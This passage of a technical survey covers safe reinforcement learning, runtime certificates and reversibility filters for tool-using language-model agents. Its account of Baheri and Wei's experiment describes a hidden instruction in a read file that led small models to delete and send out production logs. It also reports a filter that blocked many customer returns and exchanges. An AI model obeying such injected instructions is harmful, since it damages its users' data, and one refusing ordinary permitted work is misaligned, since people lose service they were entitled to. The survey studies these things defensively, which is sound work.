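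With a limit of 0.13, the minimum-risk policy's risk was under the limit in all 25 non-error cells, and its value averaged 0.442 over starting cells. From (3,3) it headed for the far goal, although the near one was two moves away. The policy that maximised value had a mean value of 0.46, but its risk was over the limit in (5,2) and (2,5), both next to error cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, whose risk was under the limit in all 25 cells.

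Ignoring risk entirely therefore raised the mean value by only 0.018, or about 4%. The two policies have similar values partly because an agent that enters an error state loses its chance of a reward. If the agent could enter error states and still collect its full reward, the gap between the safest and the most rewarding policy could be much larger.

### Four kinds of limit on bad states

Geibel and Wysotzki limit the probability of ever entering an error state, but much of the later work limits a different quantity. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a list of bad states that need not end the run, these reduce to four requirements. In the table, N is the number of steps a run spends in bad states.

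| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected visits | E[N] ≤ d |
| Limit on the probability of ever entering | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ |
| Limit at every step | P(bad state at step t) ≤ δₜ, for every t |
| Certainty of staying within a limit | P(N ≤ d) = 1 |

Three policies with 100-step episodes show how much these measures can differ. Policy A spends one step in a bad state in every episode, at a random moment. Policy B spends all 100 steps in bad states in one episode out of 100, and none in the others. Policy C spends one step in a bad state in half of its episodes, always at step 50.

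| Policy | Expected visits | Probability of ever entering | Highest probability at any step | Most visits in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A and B have the same expected number of visits to bad states and the same probability of being in one at any given step, but A enters a bad state in every episode and B in only one out of 100. C has the fewest expected visits but by far the highest probability of being in a bad state at a single step.

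A limit on the expected number of visits to a bad state is a form of the usual limit on average cost. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a limit can allow violations in every run, which makes it unsuitable for tasks like driving, where even one collision is unacceptable. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection for Mars rovers, which engineers want to be safe with high probability, not just on average.

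A limit at every step is useful when the limit changes over time, as speed limits do along a road. But it does little to limit the risk over a whole episode. Policy A meets a limit of 1% at every step and still enters a bad state in every episode.

Certainty is the strictest requirement, and often no policy can meet it. In the grid world, an agent next to an error cell can always slip into it. Even without such slips, an agent can reach a state where every action breaks the limit, for example if the limit on the next step's cost is 0.1 and every action has a cost of 0.5. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the agent can make an emergency stop that returns it to the start. Their algorithm estimates the cost of each action, with a margin of error, and permits only actions whose cost would stay within the limit even at the top of that margin. If there are none, the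 agent makes the emergency stop before it breaks the limit, and the algorithm penalises the action that led there. The guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty, because the true cost may lie outside the margin.

The same method can enforce a limit on the total over a run. If the agent may be in bad states for at most three steps and has already been in them for two, the remaining one becomes the limit for the next step.

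### Why the probability of entry never exceeds expected visits

Suppose one marks each run 1 if it enters a bad state at least once and 0 if it never does. A run marked 0 has no visits, and a run marked 1 has at least one, so the mark is never higher than the number of visits. The average mark, which is the probability of ever entering, is therefore never higher than the average number of visits:

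P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

A run of 100 steps has at most 100 visits, so the probability of entering is also at least one hundredth of the expected number of visits. If the expected number of visits is one, the probability can therefore be anything from 1% to 100%, and policies B and A are the two extremes. The probability equals the expected number of visits when no run has more than one visit. Geibel and Wysotzki's construction ensures this by ending the run at the first error.

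A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of entering a bad state can therefore limit expected visits to 0.05. In a run of 100 steps, this means being in bad states at most 0.05% of the time on average. Keeping the share of time below 5% would not be enough, since policy A's share is 1% and its chance of entering a bad state is still above 5%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that this looser kind of limit is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole run, and adds a margin to tighten it.

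Visits add up along a run, just as rewards do, so ordinary algorithms can handle a limit on expected visits. But the limit also rules out some acceptable policies. Limiting expected visits to 0.01 guarantees at most a 1% chance of entering a bad state, but it excludes Policy B, which has a 1% chance of entering one and averages one visit per run. The best policy that meets the limit on visits may therefore earn less reward than the best policy that meets the limit on probability.

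Chen and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return is less than λδ if the agent's policy class can represent any policy. Here δ is the permitted probability of entering a bad state, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit on visits, which measures how much the expected return could rise if that limit were slightly looser. When δ is 0, both limits require the agent never to enter a bad state, and the difference disappears. When δ is small but positive, the difference need not be small, because λ may rise as the limit tightens.

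### Limits on entering bad states for a humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used this bound to train controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. They defined bad states as those that broke physical limits. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, roll by no more than 0.35 radians, pitch by no more than 0.5 radians and keep its centre of pressure within the area of support under its feet. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and from the edge of the arena.

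In an episode of n steps, each step in a bad state had a cost of 1 − δ/n, and every other step had a cost of −δ/n. The expected total cost is at most 0 exactly when the expected number of bad steps is at most δ. The humanoid made 500 decisions in each ten-second episode, and δ was 0.1, so each good step had a cost of −0.0002 and each bad step had a cost of 0.9998. Ten episodes with one bad step between them would have a total cost of 0. The cost used in practice was smoother and was less negative for steps close to the limits.

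They also derived a way to train directly on the probability of entry, but this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. Each episode produces only one yes-or-no result, however many steps it contains.

Their algorithm first calculates the update that an ordinary learning algorithm, PPO, would make. It keeps that update if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise looks for the closest one that does. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with substantially fewer violations than under PPO, and eventually earned a comparable reward. On a squatting task, the algorithm was safer than CPO, which limits expected cost, and performed better. PPO with a penalty for bad states did about as well, but only when the penalty was the right size, which varied from task to task. The trained policies also worked on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided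 approaching obstacles.

These are good practical results, but the theory does not guarantee them. Mestres and colleagues discounted later costs by a factor of 0.99 per step because learning worked better that way. For 500 steps and δ = 0.1, their formula then gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of entering a bad state, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Restoring the 10% guarantee would require a constraint about 30 times as strict. They also acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some of the theory's other assumptions, including the number of runs needed for each update.

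A list of bad states can treat harms of very different severity as equal. Under the physical limits, a brief roll of 0.36 radians counts as entering a bad state, just as a fall does. Counting visits partly distinguishes the two, since a robot that stays on the ground spends more steps in bad states, but it measures how long a violation lasts rather than how much damage it does.

### A certificate for tool-using language-model agents

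A robot's physical limits are easy to express as states. This is harder for an agent built on a language model, which acts by making *tool calls*, such as commands to read or delete a file. Its full state is the transcript of everything it has read and done, which keeps growing. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether it is inside a protected directory. Each combination of answers is a state. The states in which an irreversible harmful call has happened are absorbing, because nothing the agent does later can undo the call.

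They then calculate the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause within a fixed number of calls. The controller is whatever chooses the calls, in this case the language model. With k calls left, the worst-case risk in state s is

V(s, k) = the maximum over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1)

V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once the agent has handed control to a human, which it can do at any time. The sum is over every possible next state s′. The calculation is the same as for the can-collecting robot, except that it assumes the agent takes the most dangerous permitted action at each step. For that robot, the worst controller always searches, so the worst-case risk over three periods from a full charge is 23%. If the designer forbids searching on a low battery, the worst-case risk falls to 0.

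The probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past runs. They use the worst set of probabilities that is plausible given the data. If the logs contain too few examples of a call in some state, they assume the worst result that the engineer considers possible. A filter then forbids calls one at a time until the worst-case risk is within the chosen limit. The limit holds for any controller behind the filter, with 95% confidence in their experiments, so the owner can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

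The first test of the method used a grid world whose true probabilities were known. From 12,000 logged episodes and with a risk limit of 10%, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, but the filter was so cautious that it forbade about half of all combinations of state and action.

The main test used a simulated file system, with a 5% limit on risk over ten calls. The agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. It could do harm in two ways: by getting access to production files before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler method, which treated the observed frequencies as exact, estimated the risk as zero and forbade nothing, and a controller designed to do harm then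 succeeded every time. Baheri and Wei's filter was more conservative where data were missing and blocked both routes, while forbidding only about four of the 96 combinations.

They then put seven controllers behind this filter for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two randomness settings. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the filter blocked it and prompted the model again, ending the episode at the fourth refusal in a row. The table shows results for five of the controllers, with the language models' sizes in billions of parameters.

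| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Successful, no filter | Successful, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B, more randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes had an unsafe outcome. With 95% confidence, each controller's unsafe rate is therefore below 2%, and the average over all seven is below 0.29%. Without the filter, the hidden instruction worked in 31 of 39 episodes on the 7B model run with no randomness. The filter blocked the deletion each time without reducing the model's success rate. The 3B model did better with the filter. It tended to seek access before confirmation, and when the filter blocked this, it often went back and obtained the confirmation.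 The 1.5B model kept proposing the forbidden call and never completed the task.

### Choosing the facts and writing the list

The guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses facts that, together with the agent's next call, predict what happens next as well as the full transcript would. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs by checking whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. In the file system, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 cases with enough data. When they removed the fact that recorded confirmation, four of seven cases failed the test. The test cannot detect every kind of dependence, and they conclude that it can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove that one is adequate.

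Small mistakes can matter. By the paper's formula, if the earlier transcript could shift the next state's probabilities by a total of 0.02, the worst-case risk over ten calls could rise by 0.1, which is twice the limit in the file-system test.

A harm missing from the list is a more basic problem, because no amount of data will reveal it. For example, a call that leaks private data through a route nobody thought of would count as safe. Baheri and Wei wrote both the simulated file system and its list of harmful outcomes, so their experiment shows that the filter prevents listed harms, but not that the list would be complete in a real system.

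*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this dependence and assumes that experts in each field define what is unsafe. Its system also describes an agent's situation by yes-or-no facts, but it learns how the agent usually behaves instead of assuming the worst. While the agent runs, a monitor estimates the probability that the agent will stay out of unsafe states and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% when the monitor prompted the agent to reconsider, and task completion stayed at 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered completion further.

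Estimating risk from the agent's habits avoids forbidding calls that the agent would never misuse, but the estimates may not hold for a different agent. In Baheri and Wei's file system, a certificate that covered only the scripted agent gave a risk of zero, but a harmful controller succeeded every time.

Wang and colleagues also use an example to show how much thought a single entry can require. A household robot is cooking when its owner asks it to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. To apply this rule, the monitor has to track whether the stove is on, where the robot is and how long it has been away. If the engineer leaves the time away out of the state, the state is the same whether the robot has been gone for a minute or an hour.

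## Being able to return or stop: irreversibility and reachable safe states

An agent can be outside every error state and still have no way of avoiding one. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. Nobody would list being 8 metres from a wall as an error state. But if the car is still travelling at 10 m/s at that distance and cannot steer away, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking.

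Once the car can no longer stop in time, its risk under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition is 1 whatever the policy, so the definition does capture the problem. A designer also needs to know the last state from which the car could still have stopped.

### The safe set and how to compute it

The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid the error states for the whole period considered. The car's state is its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. Its safe set contains every state in which d is at least v²/10.

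Most systems have no such simple formula, and engineers compute the set with a method called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. They start with a margin h(s), which is negative in error states and positive elsewhere. For the car, h is the distance to the wall, and a negative value is how far past the wall the car would have gone. The value V(s) is the smallest margin along the run if the agent acts as safely as it can. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the recursion in its plainest form, where s′ is the state that follows action a:

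V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

The computation starts with V = h and applies the recursion repeatedly, extending the horizon by one step each time. With one-second steps, full braking takes the car from 8 metres before the wall at 10 m/s to 0.5 metres before it at 5 m/s. Continued braking would bring the car to rest 2 metres past the wall.

| Seconds ahead | V at 8 metres and 10 m/s |
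|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | min(8, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| 2 | min(8, 0.5, −2) = −2 |

Looking further ahead doesn't change the value, because the car has stopped. A designer who looked only one second ahead would have classed this state as safe. From 12 metres, the value settles at 2, so the car can stop with 2 metres to spare.

The agent can avoid failure from a state if and only if V is zero or positive there. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that the set of these safe states contains every other set of acceptable states that the agent could keep itself inside. A designer who uses it therefore rules out no more states than necessary.

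The recursion can also include disturbances such as wind or a slippery road. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent picks the best action and is then met with the worst disturbance in an assumed range. If a wet road might reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 12.5 metres, and 12 metres is no longer safe. Because this version uses no probabilities, it gives full weight to every disturbance in the range, however rare, and leaves out any outside it.

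### Barrier functions and safety filters

Baheri and Wei's calculation for tool calls assumed that the agent would always take the most dangerous permitted action. The safe set is instead based on the agent taking the safest action, so being in it protects the car only if something makes the car brake in time. A *safety filter*, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, can do this. The filter in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does not intervene until a violation is imminent, then switches abruptly to a safe fallback policy. With this filter, the car would hold 10 m/s until it was 10 metres from the wall and then brake as hard as it could.

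A *control barrier function* allows a smoother response. It is a function B of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside. An action passes the test if the next state s′ satisfies

B(s′) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(s)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If B is not negative now, it will not be negative after the action, so an agent that always passes the test never leaves the set. With γ = 1, the agent may go straight to the edge of the set in one step. With a smaller γ, it has to approach the edge gradually.

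For the car, B can be d − v²/10, the distance it would have left after an emergency stop. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, B is 10. With γ = 0.5 and one-second steps, B must be at least 5 after the next step. Holding its speed would reduce B to 0, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2.2 m/s² or more, even though it could travel another 10 metres at its current speed before it had to brake fully.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls the discrete-time barrier condition a "one-step-ahead safety filter". Because the condition checks only the next step, B has to account for everything after it. If a designer used the distance to the wall as B, with γ = 1, a car 15 metres away and moving at 10 m/s could hold its speed and pass the test, because it would still be 5 metres from the wall a second later. It would then need 10 metres to stop, and no action would pass. Reachability avoids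 this mistake because V takes the future into account and can serve as the barrier. Other designs use CVaR in the test instead of the worst case.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* also describes *predictive* safety filters, which do not need a map of the whole safe set. At each step, the filter looks for a plan that stays within the limits for a fixed number of steps and ends somewhere known to be safe. For the car, this could be any plan that ends with it stopped before the wall.

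### The cost of a model and of extra dimensions

To compute V, an engineer needs a model that predicts the next state for every action. The standard method divides the state space into a grid and calculates V in every cell, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a fast solver for graphics processors. For a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 grid points per dimension, or about 920,000 cells, the solver took 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per dimension it took 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that updates its controls 30 times a second.

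The state of a flying drone can easily have 13 dimensions. At 31 points per dimension and the same speed per cell, the calculation would take more than 13,000 years.

Because the safe set takes so much computation, engineers have usually computed it once, in advance, and had the robot look up the result. Weekly and Bayen point out that a stored set's guarantee goes out of date when conditions change. If the road is icier than the model assumed, the car's stored safe set contains states from which the car can no longer stop. Their solver is fast enough to recompute the set as a robot moves, but only for problems with up to four dimensions.

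One way around the limit is to filter something simpler. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a thesis, applies its filter to a humanoid's three velocity commands (forward, sideways and turning) instead of to all its joints. Another way is to approximate V with a neural network. Feng and colleagues train theirs backwards in time from the end of the period, where V equals the margin. In an 80-dimensional test problem with a known answer, the network accepted about 2% of the states it should have rejected.

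An approximation like this is no longer a guarantee, so Feng and colleagues also tested the learned sets statistically. In a 13-dimensional task, a drone had to fly through a gate without breaking its speed limits. The network classed 3.73% of the state space as safe, and the test certified nearly all of that (3.65% of the state space) as having a failure rate of at most 1%. The certified share is small mostly because gravity makes failure inevitable from most random starting states. Neither of the two other learning methods they tried produced a set they could certify.

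They also used a learned value function as a barrier for a simulated race car that sees the track as an image. A poorly tuned controller crashed in 56% of runs on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. With the filter, it never crashed in 50 runs of 40 seconds. Fifty clean runs are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. On a small physical car, the filtered controller completed ten laps without a collision, while the unfiltered one hit something three times on its first lap.

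### Exploring only where the agent can get back

A learning agent usually starts without a good model and has to explore to get one. Standard exploration methods send it to the states it has visited least. Their guarantees assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. (The word has a different meaning when applied to rewards over time.) This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because after a crash it cannot fly back to where it took off. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue that most physical systems would likewise break before they had explored much.

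They define safety as a preserved ability to return. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random moment. A policy is safe at a level of, say, 98% if there is a return policy that would then get the agent back to its home state with a probability of at least 98%:

P(the agent gets home after being recalled) ≥ 0.98

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

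This definition doesn't need a list of bad states, so it can catch harms that nobody thought to list. For example, it covers a rover trapped in a kind of hole that nobody foresaw. But it misses any harm that leaves the agent able to return, such as a scratched wall or a leaked document.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that some simpler definitions do not work, such as marking each state or action as safe or unsafe. If a rope bridge breaks on one crossing in a hundred, it may be acceptable for a policy to cross it twice but not hundreds of times, although each crossing is the same action in the same state.

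An agent can also plan with the average of all the models it considers possible. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be always open or always locked. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, its chance of getting home is 50%.

Even if every possible environment has a way back, the agent must also know which way to go. If the route home is left in one environment and up in another, and the agent cannot tell the environments apart, it may choose wrongly.

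Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first calculates a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the best exploration policy that keeps the average of these estimates above the required level across the states the agent might be in when it is recalled.

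They tested the algorithm on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
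| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover learned least when it planned without considering whether it could return, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among rovers with a safety requirement, those allowed more risk learned more. The requirement also slowed planning, from 1.6 seconds per move without it to about 6 seconds at the 98% level.

### Safe, reachable and returnable: the 2016 Mars simulation

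*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the ability to return with a limit the agent must never break. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets an agent visit a state only if the state satisfies the limit, the agent can reach it from states already known to be safe, and the agent can return from it while staying within the limit throughout.

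The algorithm assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states satisfy the limit. It estimates whether a state does from nearby measurements, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The algorithm treats a state as safe if even the pessimistic end of the margin satisfies the limit. The agent then measures the most uncertain of the permitted states that might extend the safe area. The agent has to start in a state already known to be safe.

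Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement and stayed out of the crater.

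The rover had to check both the slope limit and whether it could return. A version that checked only the slope limit got stuck. Going down into the crater broke no rule, just as the car broke none by being 8 metres from the wall. A version that checked only for a way back assumed that it could reach every point on the map, and it eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The proof guarantees that, with high probability, the rover never breaks the limit during the whole exploration. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than the proof requires, aiming for safety at each measurement instead of over the entire run. They also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good coverage.

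### Learning from data which actions cannot be undone

These methods use a model to calculate the way back. An agent without a model can learn from experience how likely it is to get back. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy, the *reset policy*, to return the agent to its starting state. The agent uses the reset policy's estimate of its success to check actions before taking them. If a return looks unlikely after an action, the agent abandons the attempt and resets.

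*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) does without a reset policy. It defines an action's *degree of reversibility* as the highest probability, under any policy, of getting back to the state in which the agent took the action. The degree is 1 if the agent can certainly get back and 0 if it never can.

They estimate this indirectly by training a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. A vase is always intact before it is broken, so the network soon learns to order the two with confidence. If the agent often walks back and forth between two rooms, the network's predictions will be little better than chance. High confidence about the order therefore suggests that the change is hard to undo.

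Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the method's score is at least half the probability that the agent's current policy would return to the earlier state. A score close to zero therefore means that this policy is unlikely to undo the action, but another policy might undo it easily. For example, opening a door can look irreversible if the agent never closes doors. Even if the current policy takes every action at least 10% of the time, an action that can certainly be undone in three steps may score as low as 0.1³/2 = 0.0005.

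One version of the method uses the score to penalise actions that seem hard to undo, but the agent may still take them if the reward is high enough. The other rejects any action whose score is below a threshold and makes the agent choose again.

With the penalty, an agent did better at Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can easily get one stuck. It consistently solved all 1,000 levels used. The network also had to learn that some moves can be undone only by a long detour, including a push against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to reverse.

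They tested rejection on a task in which stepping on grass spoils it permanently. The agent learned to reach its goal without damaging any grass during training, though more slowly. In a pole-balancing task, even an agent acting at random seemed able to balance the pole indefinitely once the filter rejected hard-to-reverse moves. These are small simulations in which a random agent can safely gather data. An agent in the real world would have to do irreversible things, or watch others do them, before it could learn to recognise them.

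### Sorting tool calls by whether they can be undone

Designers can often judge in advance whether a language-model agent's tool call can be undone. Several proposals from 2026 sort calls into classes on this basis. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies five classes to 536 tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
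|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can make up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can undo or make up for the effect | Never act without approval | 115 |

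An agent can exactly restore an earlier state only if a full record of that state exists, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Each tool gets a class based on its broadest effect, and rules about a call's details can lower the class for that call. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview mode that changes nothing, so a rule can give preview calls a lower class. These rules have to be narrow, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes something. A tool that is not in the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted source has labelled it. An owner can also lower some calls to R1 by saving a copy before each one, but if the copy fails, the original class applies.

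Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, and its labels are far from settled. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and most of the others were higher than the registry's. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

They then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of a language-model agent, some of which contained hidden malicious instructions. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simple rule that requires approval for any call that writes data. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more times than under the simple rule.

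All 11 additional catches came from treating web requests as possible data leaks once the agent had read something. A request for a web page can carry private information to an outsider, even though fetching a page looks harmless. The result therefore supports tracking what the agent has already read more than it supports the five classes.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead has a program search for a way to undo each call before the agent makes it. People first write down which actions reverse or compensate for which others. The program then assembles a sequence of undoing steps and scores each step from 0 to 1, with lower scores for partial remedies such as a cancellation with a fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

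Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The filter improved task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. It helped four of the six models with airline tasks, but this may have been due to refusing calls in general. No airline action has an exact reversal, so when they allowed only exact reversals, the filter refused almost every change. One model's score still improved about as much as with the full system (0.087 and 0.080).

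*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses similar classes for a different purpose, to help an agent adapt when the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Its algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and cannot be exactly undone, then goes back to just before it. In simulated tasks, this discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, with results of similar quality.

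### Where undo fails

How an action is classed depends on what counts as undoing it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting. If it contained a password or a medical record, neither correcting nor deleting the message will make the recipient forget what it said.

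Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later change. Merging the versions kept the later change, but when both edits affected the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A check that only compared the restored file with the original would have counted restoring the saved copy as a complete success.

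Other failures depended on details that can't be inferred from the tool's name. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, has a standard command for undoing a commit (a saved set of changes). The command worked in an ordinary case, but when the commit completed a merge of two versions, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

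In each case, whether the agent could undo the action depended on something outside the call, such as a later edit or the type of text box. A classifier given only the call therefore has an incomplete description of the state.

### Irreversible actions that are harmless or wanted

One objection is that many irreversible actions are harmless, and some are the point of the task. A courier robot that hands over a parcel cannot take it back. In Sokoban, the player may have to push a box into a corner permanently because its target is there. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that irreversibility can be desirable, since it can remove a risk permanently. Their penalty can be turned into a reward for tasks that call for irreversible actions.

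In Kang and colleagues' experiment, a filter that ignored this often blocked customers' returns and exchanges in the retail tasks because they had effects outside the system. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges, and the average task score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Many of the blocked requests may have been legitimate, but Kang and colleagues did not label which ones were.

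For physical agents, the safe set partly answers the objection, because it does not require that the agent can go back. A car that enters a one-way street cannot return the way it came, but it is in the safe set if it can still stop before hitting anything. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition is stricter and requires that the agent can get home. That makes sense when nobody knows which states are dangerous, but it also rules out a one-way trip to a good destination.

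Reversible actions can also do harm. An agent that cuts off a hospital's power for an hour can switch it back on, but patients may have died in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore intend their classes to be used alongside judgements of severity and permission. Reversibility indicates how much of a mistake can be put right, but not how likely the mistake is or how much harm it would do before anyone corrected it. Which changes count against the agent depends on a separate choice of baseline, such as what would have happened had it done nothing.

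This makes irreversibility a better reason to ask for approval than to refuse outright, but people who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded data, the agent had successfully completed 770 ordinary runs. Under their system, only 119 of those would have finished without a request for approval.

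## Side effects: measuring which states an agent puts out of reach

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way. If nobody has listed a broken vase as an error state, breaking it adds nothing to the robot's risk under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition.

An agent's return may not reflect the damage it does. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a box, minus 1 for every step beyond the shortest route. The shortest route breaks a vase and always earns 10, while a detour with two extra steps avoids the vase and always earns 8. Both returns have zero variance, and VaR and CVaR favour the shortest route because the reward ignores the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that penalising risk can keep an agent from getting trapped or damaged, because that would lower its reward. It does not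 keep the agent from damaging its surroundings in ways that the reward function omits.

Researchers call such unnecessary changes *side effects*. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalise the agent for putting states out of reach, whatever those states are. Breaking a vase is penalised because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

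### Relative reachability in a room with two vases

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the maximum over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. When γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to y.

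The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/number of states) · Σ over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The *relative reachability* penalty, d, is the average loss of reachability. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · d, where β is the weight on the penalty.

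Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a world that contains two vases, A and B, and an agent that can break either. The table gives the reachability of the four possible states for γ = 0.9, and the penalty when the baseline is the state with both vases intact.

| Target state | From both intact | From only A broken | From both broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
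| Only B broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
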